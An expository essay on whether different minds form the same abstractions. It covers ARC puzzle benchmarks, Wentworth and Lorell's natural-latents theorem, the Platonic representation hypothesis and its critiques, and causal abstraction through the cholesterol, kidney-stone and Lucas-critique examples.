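*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in ways other than solving the puzzle. For each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, sort valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. Five models from early 2026 solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the original puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five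 independent tests would pass them all only 59 per cent of the time. More tellingly, models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. On 50 new puzzles they passed all five tests only 1 to 8 per cent of the time, but there is no human score for comparison, and most of the models had little time to reason.

A rule can also work on one grid and fail on the next. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, fully solved 2 per cent of the puzzles, but with 24 examples of each it fully solved 58 per cent. Many of its failures therefore came from having too few examples to identify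 the rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at which puzzles the networks represented as similar. Qwen's internal states for two puzzles tended to be closer if the puzzles shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than if they shared a concept in the designers' scheme. On a measure where chance is 50 per cent, operations scored 73 and concepts 64. The network's grouping isn't necessarily worse, because someone who has to draw the final grid needs to know what to do to the objects, just as someone interested in flight has good reason to group bats with eagles. However, the researchers haven't shown that the network uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

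The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, makes it harder to succeed with the wrong rule. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or the goal. A player who takes ten times as many actions as a skilled human beginner gets 1 per cent of a level's points, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with such software, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

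GPT-6 Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. A rule that fits the first few moves by accident usually leads to wasted moves later, so the low action count is much better evidence of a working abstraction than one correct grid. The shorthand might still divide the games differently from how their designers did.

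## Would different minds form the same abstractions?

The orbit experiments show that networks can predict the same thing with different abstractions, but such cases could be exceptions. David Lewis thought some groupings fit the world itself better than others. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, turned a related idea into a conjecture about physical systems and whatever learns about them. In 2021 he set out this *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which combines three claims.

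1. Far from a system, very little of the information about it matters. The sun contains more than 10⁵⁷ particles, but its pull on the Earth depends almost entirely on its total mass and the position of its centre.
2. Many kinds of learner, including minds and machines built quite differently, find roughly the same small summaries.
3. These summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

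"Far" can also mean much later, or in another thing of the same kind. The first claim is about physics and could be true even if the others are false. Machines might all settle on summaries that no human language has words for, which would fit the second claim but not the third. If all three are true, researchers should be able to look inside an AI system and find something close to the human concept of a tree or a person.

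### When one agent's concept must be contained in another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each may explain the observations with a different latent variable. Whether translation is guaranteed depends on two conditions on a latent variable.

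- **Mediation:** once an agent knows the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough by itself to work out the latent variable.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Suppose a printer makes two posters on paper of the same colour, either red or blue, and puts a separately chosen random number on each. The colour is a natural latent because anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one poster by seeing the other, and either poster alone reveals it.

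Bob's latent variable might be stranger, such as the colour together with the number on the first poster. This satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the second poster doesn't show the first one's number. Still, anyone who knows Bob's variable also knows Alice's. More generally, by the theorem, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whenever hers is natural and his satisfies mediation.

If the conditions hold exactly, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Alice's latent can still be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has just one value.

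Alice can't get this guarantee without redundancy. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, looking at it again reveals nothing more about X₂. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. When both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two divide the cases into the same groups and differ only in what the groups are called.

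Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose wet and dry days are equally common, and tomorrow's weather matches today's three times out of four. Only a constant satisfies redundancy, because nothing that varies can be determined with certainty from today's weather alone and also from tomorrow's alone, but a constant can't explain why the two days tend to match.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once the latent is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only one of the two, taking whichever leaves more. If Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, then

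uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to only small errors in translation.

### A coin and two batches of flips

In their worked example, a third agent, Carol, flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is its chance of landing heads, and Carol starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since she can learn about the second batch from the first only by learning about the bias.

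Now let the other latent be which side came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines this, and the second batch nearly always gives the same answer unless the coin is almost fair. Coins within about 3 percentage points of fair make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and for those the answer is close to 50/50, which suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

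By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch. The first batch's own redundancy error is zero, so a more careful calculation halves the limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

But the winning side is not a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches share. With no latent, the two batches carry about 3.9 bits of information about each other. The table compares several things Carol might remember.

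| What Carol remembers | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.9 | 0 |
| the side that won the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| which tenth of the scale the bias lies in | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| the number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 6.1 |

Remembering more lowers the mediation error but raises the redundancy error, because one batch can't supply all the detail. The exact bias isn't in the table because it has unlimited decimal places, and a batch only narrows it down to within a percentage point or two. With a million flips in each batch, Carol could divide the scale into about 316 parts instead of ten. The batches would then share much more information, but the two errors would stay about the same.

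Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent because separate batches of rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. The estimates are close in the ordinary sense, but the match is rougher than this description suggests when measured in bits. A gas in equilibrium is a better example. Even a small part of a bottle of air contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, and parts that are not too close together are almost independent once the temperature is known.

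### What the theorem takes for granted

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has criticized the hypothesis, as have Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed the research at length in 2023. Much of the disagreement is about how far the mathematics supports the three claims.

Relevance seems to depend on the observer. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the idea, a tick's world consists of differences in warmth and a bat's consists of echoes. The theorem applies only after someone has chosen X₁ and X₂, and a tick and a bat would choose differently. Even observers with the same senses may need different distinctions, as someone with an umbrella and someone with a kite do.

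Redundancy partly explains how different minds could form the same abstractions. Two people who put thermometers at opposite ends of a bottle measure different molecules but get the same temperature. A natural latent leaves traces in many places, so observers can find it without looking in the same place, as long as their senses can register it. A bat and a person can both locate a wall, but only the person can tell its colour.

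Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation. A mind with limited memory that has to predict one part of the world from another would tend to store it. They offer this as an intuition and haven't proved it. It is most plausible for a mind that can't foresee which predictions it will need. A mind with a settled goal can often store less, keeping only what changes its decisions.

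There are also too many natural latents for any mind to learn them all. Dogs have a lot in common, but so do grey dogs, grey dogs with three legs, and the dogs of one village. The theorem doesn't determine which of these groups deserves a concept. Someone who compares two large batches of dogs to find out what dogs have in common must also have picked out the dogs first, which looks like the circularity that Geach found in Locke. A program can avoid this circularity by guessing the groups and then refining them, as with the information bottleneck, but it still needs a list of features to start with.

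The theorem's assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is strong. People who sort emeralds by "green" and by "grue" make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It covers only agents who have already solved Goodman's riddle in the same way. A far better informed AI would also predict many things differently from a person.

One defence of the assumption is that the agents have to agree only about X₁ and X₂ and may disagree about everything else. A physicist and a cook can share the concept of temperature without agreeing about quarks. But the theorem requires this agreement to be exact, even though it allows for errors in mediation and redundancy. It also requires Bob's latent to account for everything that connects the two observations, which few everyday concepts do.

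Finally, the theorem is about what information one latent contains, not how easy it is to extract. If Bob remembers every flip in the first batch, he has enough information to estimate the coin's bias, but he may never have calculated it. He could even store the record in code. Similarly, the network trained on orbits contained information about force that didn't guide what it learned next.

The 2025 theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common in the physical world, that learners will use them, or that human words refer to them. Wentworth and Lorell call the conditions "a first step". The theorem does make progress by covering approximate cases and giving explicit limits on the error. It also makes the hypothesis easier to test, because a researcher can check whether a proposed concept satisfies the two conditions. As evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that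 babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so most of the work of picking out possible meanings must happen earlier. They also cite research on neural networks.

### Networks that see and networks that read

The best-known paper in this research is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them come to represent the things that cast them.

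Two networks' internal numbers can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared which items each network represents as similar. They gave photographs from Wikipedia to a vision network and the photographs' captions to a language network. For each photograph, they found the ten nearest photographs in the vision network's representation and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language network's. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten photographs. The average fraction that match is the *neighbour overlap*, which is 1 if all ten match for every photograph.

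Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied more. But the highest overlap between vision and language was 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Picking neighbours at random from the 1,024 photographs would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

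They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. An ideal network of this kind represents the similarity of a and b, apart from a constant, as

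log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs a tenth of the time, they would coincide 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 4 per cent of the time, the similarity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one phrase, and that different events never share either. The pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching phrases, so a network that sees and a network that reads arrive at the same similarities.

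Real pictures and phrases don't match up one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". As their argument would suggest, more detailed captions increased the overlap. They also estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together, using images and text separately. Both sets of estimates roughly matched the similarities people perceive. This is some of the better evidence for the third claim, though colour is an unusually simple domain. For furniture, fruit and clothing, the groups that Shani and colleagues found in language models matched human categories only roughly.

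### Bigger networks look more alike by chance

Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest. Another measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items. CKA also rises as language models improve, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the rise comes from the size of the networks. The rise is therefore weaker evidence for convergence than it first appeared.

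Suppose two networks describe each of n items with d random numbers. Their CKA will be about d/(n + d), even though the two sets of numbers are unrelated. With 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers for each, the CKA is about 0.8. In so many dimensions, random items are all about equally unlike one another, so both networks produce a table in which each item resembles only itself. The effect is smaller for real representations, which are far from random, but wider networks still get higher scores. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 32-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 768 chances of a lucky match.

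Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, then calculating the best match again. They repeated this many times and set a threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is (score − t)/(1 − t), or zero if the original score was below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

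When they applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student, and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

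But neighbour overlap is local and CKA is global, and only CKA takes account of how similar the items are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. For each network they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted how many links two networks shared. This measure covers the whole arrangement but ignores the lengths of the links. The number of shared links still rose with the networks' capacity after correction. The rise became much weaker when the lengths also had to match closely, and the same happened with neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

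The new measure may be less global than it looks, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks shared, so the measure mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction for size, because adjusting a maximum taken over many layers can by itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, a drop they could predict from properties of the individual networks. When they compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend kept its direction after correction. The original evidence for global convergence was too weak, but these results leave open whether it occurs.

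### Broad categories match but details don't

With only 1,024 photographs, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest match to a photograph of a sports car may just be another vehicle, and two networks can both select it because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a vision network's neighbours and a language network's neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision network might find a car in the same pose, while the language network might find a caption about the same model of car.

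An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Ten neighbours make up about 1 per cent of a collection of 1,024, but matching ten out of 15 million is a far stricter test, which Shi and colleagues say accounts for at least part of the fall. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1 per cent at every size, the overlap stayed stable. Much higher scores are possible on the strict test, though, since pairs of vision networks or pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

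The conditions for a natural latent suggest one reason for this pattern. A photograph and its caption can both reveal that there is a car. The car's pose is usually only in the photograph, and its model name may be only in the caption, so neither detail is redundant. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect two networks to agree about something that only one of them can observe.

This can't be the full explanation. Koepke and colleagues gave the language networks captions of up to 500 words, but agreement with the vision networks stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between images, vision and language networks then agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as vision networks agreed with each other. The remaining difference seems to lie in how the networks arrange the details, although even a long caption leaves out much of what a photograph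 shows.

### Are untrained networks more alike?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if experience of the same world made networks alike. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. Neighbour overlap, measured with five neighbours, was 0.435 for the trained models and 0.592 for the untrained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from the models' shared design.

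The CKA figures are hard to interpret because they aren't corrected for network width, and 800 problems are few compared with the size of these networks. Width can't explain the neighbour overlap, since chance alone would give less than 0.01. But even an untrained network preserves some of the similarity in its input, so two problems that share many words probably produce similar activity whatever the weights are. All the models were given the same problems, so their neighbours could overlap even if the models had learned nothing.

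The result also depends on which part of the network researchers compare. The middle layers of the trained models had a CKA of 0.944, well above the average for untrained models, but layers after the point where the answer starts to form had a CKA of only 0.274. Training may therefore make networks more alike in how they represent a problem but less alike in how they use that representation to produce an answer.

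Trained models resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Agreement between models is therefore not a reliable sign that they have represented something correctly.

These results count against treating any similarity between language models as evidence of a shared picture of the world. They are less of a problem for comparisons between vision and language models. One network receives pixels and the other receives words, so their inputs could share a pattern of similarities only to the extent that similar photographs have similar captions.

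Networks can also become more alike by learning to predict the same world. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. The predicting networks had the same design but received their input from different vision networks. Early in training, most of them were less alike than those vision networks, but several grew more alike as they learned. The exception was a network whose input came from a ResNet, an older type of vision network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's architecture, but the predicting network was also the worst at most of the tasks, so it may have learned less.

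### Shared reality or shared data?

Most large networks learn from the internet, so they might agree because they were trained on much the same material. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and others as showing that overlap in data and tasks makes networks similar. The results of Huh and colleagues also support this explanation. Of the vision networks they compared, those trained on images together with their captions were the most similar to language models, and further training to sort images into fixed categories reduced the similarity.

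Networks trained only on images also overlapped with language models, though, so the overlap doesn't require training on the same files. But people chose what to photograph and write about, and they choose dogs far more often than patches of bare soil. Two networks could learn these shared human interests from separate data. Researchers also choose which networks to build and keep. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers aim for systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds would work as well.

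Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones. They explain this as each network making a noisy estimate of the same underlying pattern, with noise roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples. A word with 100 times as many examples would then have a tenth of the noise. This supports the idea that the networks are converging on something, but it could be the statistics of written English as easily as the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, which infers from the similarity of representations that a single reality lies behind them.

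Shared data and a shared reality overlap as explanations, since the data are partly a record of reality. People write that dogs bark because dogs do bark. To separate the two, researchers could train one network on ordinary photographs and another on recordings from cameras and microphones left running in places that nobody chose for their interest. If both networks grouped dogs together and kept them apart from foxes, human selection would be a much less likely explanation. If they agreed only about walls, weather, and day and night, the natural abstraction hypothesis might hold for temperature but not for most of the things people have words for.

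## Good for intervening: when a variable that predicts well misleads about causes

Alice and Bob, the two agents in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, agree on the probability of everything they might observe, but they could still disagree about what would happen if one of them changed something. Suppose both know that rain often follows a low barometer reading. Alice thinks falling air pressure moves the needle, while Bob thinks a low needle causes the rain. They make the same forecasts, but only Bob would try to prevent rain by pushing the needle up.

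An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable to a value from outside the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(rain | low) for the chance of rain when someone sees a low barometer reading, and P(rain | do(low)) for the chance when someone forces the needle down. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021) use the barometer to explain this difference in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*. They put the second probability at zero, but it should be the ordinary chance of rain, because moving the needle does not affect whether it rains.

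An *ideal* intervention stops a variable from depending on its usual causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021). In a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, it removes every arrow pointing into the variable. A variable C is then a cause of a variable E if and only if some ideal intervention on C would change E or its probability.

### Setting a sum

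For some variables, an instruction to set them to a particular value is ambiguous. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives the hypothetical example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The example also assumes that a fifth of people have high HDL and, independently, two fifths have high LDL.

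| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Total cholesterol is useful for prediction. A doctor who learns only that a patient's total is medium should put the risk at about 61 per cent, because most people with a medium total have high LDL. But a drug that sets the total to medium could raise LDL and lower HDL, making the risk 80 per cent, or do the reverse, making it 10 per cent.

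The instruction "raise total cholesterol by 10" is ambiguous because its effect on the risk depends on how much LDL and HDL each change. Suppose each extra unit of LDL adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk and each extra unit of HDL removes 0.3. Adding 10 units of LDL raises the risk by 2 points, while adding 10 units of HDL lowers it by 3. A diet that adds 30 units of LDL and removes 20 of HDL also raises the total by 10, but it raises the risk by 12 points.

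Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention *ambiguous*. A randomised trial doesn't remove the ambiguity. If researchers use one drug to change the total, they will get a clear result, but the result won't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on patients' hearts.

The same sum can be ambiguous for one effect and not for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 30 per cent at a medium total whichever kind is high. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease. The effect of doing so on another disease is still ambiguous, because raising HDL from low to high increases the risk of that disease from 20 to 90 per cent.

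(Real HDL may be more like the barometer. People with more of it have less heart disease, but drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks. The example needs only a sum whose parts have different effects.)

### A test for summaries

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, devised a general test for whether a simple causal model is a sound summary of a detailed one. A function τ turns each detailed state into a summary, and another function ω matches each detailed intervention with an intervention on the summary. The two models are *causally consistent* if, for every intervention i that the modeller allows,

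τ(P(detail | do(i))) = P(summary | do(ω(i))).

The left side gives the probabilities obtained by intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the results. The right side gives those obtained by summarising first and then intervening in the simple model. The two must be equal.

To find how heating the bottle of air changes its pressure, we could speed up some 10²² molecules, follow them until they settle, and average the force of their impacts on the wall. Raising T in PV = NkT is quicker and gives the same answer, so an engineer can safely reason about heating the bottle without mentioning molecules.

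Total cholesterol fails the test. Setting HDL low and LDL high gives a medium total, and so does setting HDL high and LDL low. The detailed model gives a risk of 80 per cent for one of these interventions and 10 per cent for the other, but the simple model can give only one risk for "set the total to medium", so it cannot match both.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve how interventions build on one another. For example, one lamp is always on, another flickers, and a summary records only how many are lit. Switching off the flickering lamp fixes the number at one. Switching off the other lamp as well fixes it at zero. In the detailed model, the second action adds to the first, but in the summary, "set the number to zero" contradicts "set the number to one". The summary therefore fails this requirement, even if it gives the right probabilities after each action.

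Changing an average has a definite effect in some cases. Suppose that each kilogram of fertiliser adds two kilograms of wheat to a farm's harvest, whichever field the farmer puts it on. Raising the average amount of fertiliser per field by one kilogram then raises the average harvest per field by two kilograms. If some fields have poorer soil and respond differently, the effect depends on which fields get the extra fertiliser, just as the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind of cholesterol rises. Economists take a similar risk when they add up different people's work into a single quantity of labour.

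The result of the test depends on which interventions the modeller allows. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where an advertisement is equally likely to sway any member of a group. A campaign that can only choose which of two advertisements to run loses nothing by tracking each group's total instead of each person's vote. But if someone can bribe voter 3, the totals are no longer enough, because no intervention on a group's total clearly corresponds to changing that one vote.

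Beckers and Halpern think the test is too easy to pass, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences. Suppose a drug saves everyone who has gene A and would otherwise die, and kills everyone who has gene B and would otherwise live. If the genes are equally common, half the patients survive with or without the drug. A model in which the drug does nothing then gives the right probabilities, although the drug determines whether each patient lives. In a town where gene A is more common, the same model would be badly wrong. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions. One requires the two routes to agree in every individual case, not just on average. Another makes τ determine ω, because choosing ω separately can hide further differences.

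Few summaries of a brain or an economy will pass an exact test. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes work on approximate versions of the test. Researchers also use the test to check explanations of what neural networks compute, as *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

A variable that doctors can set unambiguously, such as which operation a patient has, can still mislead them if they group the wrong patients together. In 1986 C. R. Charig and colleagues compared two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery (treatment A) and removal of the stone through a small puncture (treatment B).

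| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A did better for small stones and for large ones, but B did better overall. This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951.

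Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors mostly used A on them. Three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's, so A's overall rate is close to its rate for large stones and B's is close to its rate for small ones. The bottom row is still correct for prediction. If we know only that a patient had treatment B, the probability of success is 83 per cent, partly because the patient probably had a small stone.

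A hospital that wants to give everyone the same treatment needs a different number. Its choice would leave the sizes of its patients' stones unchanged, so it should weight each success rate by how common that size is among all 700 patients:

P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, small) × P(small) + P(success | A, large) × P(large).

Small stones make up 51 per cent of the total, so A would succeed in 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 83 per cent of cases. The same calculation gives about 78 per cent for B, so the two overall rates have almost exactly swapped.

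*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows why finer groups are not always safer. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the rows now separate patients whose blood pressure was low *after* treatment from those whose blood pressure was high. Suppose also that B works partly by lowering blood pressure. Then 270 of B's patients are in the top row because B lowered their blood pressure, and comparing patients with equal blood pressure ignores one of the ways B helps. If nothing else influenced both the treatment and recovery, the hospital should now use the bottom row and choose B.

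The numbers are identical in the two stories, so no statistical calculation on them can determine which grouping to use. That depends on whether the grouping variable influenced the treatment, as stone size did, or was influenced by it, as blood pressure was. Under Pearl's *back-door criterion*, the variables to split by must not be effects of the treatment, and they must block every path between treatment and recovery in the causal diagram that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Stone size does this in the original study, since it affected both treatment and recovery.

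Splitting by something that happened before treatment can also mislead. Suppose people who live near a hospital are more likely to get treatment A and to attend a check-up beforehand, and that very sick people are also more likely to attend. Among those who attended, the ones from far away will tend to be sicker, since they were less likely to come otherwise. They are also less likely to get treatment A, so within this group A will look better than it is, even if distance has no effect on recovery and the combined figures are sound.

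The kidney-stone calculation also assumes that only stone size influenced both treatment and recovery. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) warn in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that the real problem is unknown influences. Choosing treatments at random avoids this problem, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the patient's stones, age or anything else.

Bottou and colleagues found the same problem with advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users clicked on the second advertisement on 7.5 per cent of pages when the system predicted that the top one would be popular, and on 6.2 per cent when it didn't. But when the researchers split the pages into two groups by the second advertisement's own predicted popularity, the difference reversed in both: users clicked on it less often when the top one was predicted to be popular. The most likely explanation is that people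 who are shopping click more on everything, while a popular top advertisement draws clicks away from the one below. Bottou and colleagues estimate that using the top advertisement's predicted popularity to predict clicks on the second would make the system more accurate but probably lose clicks and money, because the system would move some second advertisements to a less visible place.

### When a policy changes the regularity

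Search users are unlikely to notice how an engine places its advertisements, but people respond to a change in taxes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. The model's equations summarise how people decide what to buy or whom to hire, and these decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy gives them reason to expect something different, so the equations may change.

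Lucas gives household spending as one example, using Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of the income they expect to last, and John Muth's account of how they could judge this from past variation in their income. Suppose the share is 90 per cent, and half the variation in incomes has been lasting and half temporary. Someone who earns an extra dollar can't tell which kind of change it is, so they treat 50 cents of it as lasting and spend 45. An economist who studies past data will find that people spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. That figure will keep giving good forecasts as long as incomes vary in the same way.

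Suppose the government starts making permanent tax cuts. Once people learn that the extra money will keep coming, they spend 90 cents of each dollar. If the government instead sends out one-off payments in every recession, people learn that the money won't last and spend very little of it. The 45-cent figure described the past correctly but is wrong for both policies.

The most important dispute at the time was about inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a pattern known as the *Phillips curve*. Forecasting models built on this pattern implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that people would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, after which unemployment would return to its earlier level.

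Lucas accepts that people usually adapt slowly, and that forecasters can stay accurate by adjusting their equations as they go. His argument therefore applies most strongly to predictions about the long-run effects of a lasting change in policy. Economists responded by building models from things they hoped policy would not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Data from before a policy can't confirm that it will leave these things unchanged, which is also a causal assumption.

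### Why a coarse variable can be the better cause

Adding detail would help with cholesterol, but it can also make a causal claim worse. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Scarlet" is too specific to be the best description of the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, and "coloured" is too general, because it would have ignored a blue one. Yablo called a cause *proportional* to its effect if, like "red" here, it includes enough to bring the effect about and nothing unnecessary.

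Proportionality gives a reason to prefer coarse variables even when memory and computing power are unlimited. But applied strictly, it favours some odd causes. If the pigeon also pecks whenever it hears a bell, then "red, or accompanied by a bell" fits the pecking better than "red" does. A rule based on fit alone can't exclude this sort of predicate, just as counting instances couldn't exclude "grue". Strict proportionality also implies that the triangle's being scarlet didn't cause the pecking. That seems too strict, since painting the triangle blue would have stopped the pigeon from pecking.

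In 2016, the philosopher of science James Woodward proposed a longer list of criteria, as rules of thumb that depend on the investigator's goals. He recommends variables that people could in principle set, whose effects don't depend on how someone sets them, and whose relations hold in many circumstances. It should also be possible to set each variable in a model independently of the others. Total cholesterol fails the second criterion because its effects depend on how someone changes it. A model that includes it alongside LDL and HDL also fails the last criterion, since nobody can raise the total while holding both parts fixed. The 45 cents in the spending example comes from a relation that holds in too few circumstances. These criteria would exclude many bad variables, but they can conflict, and Woodward gives no formula for weighing them.

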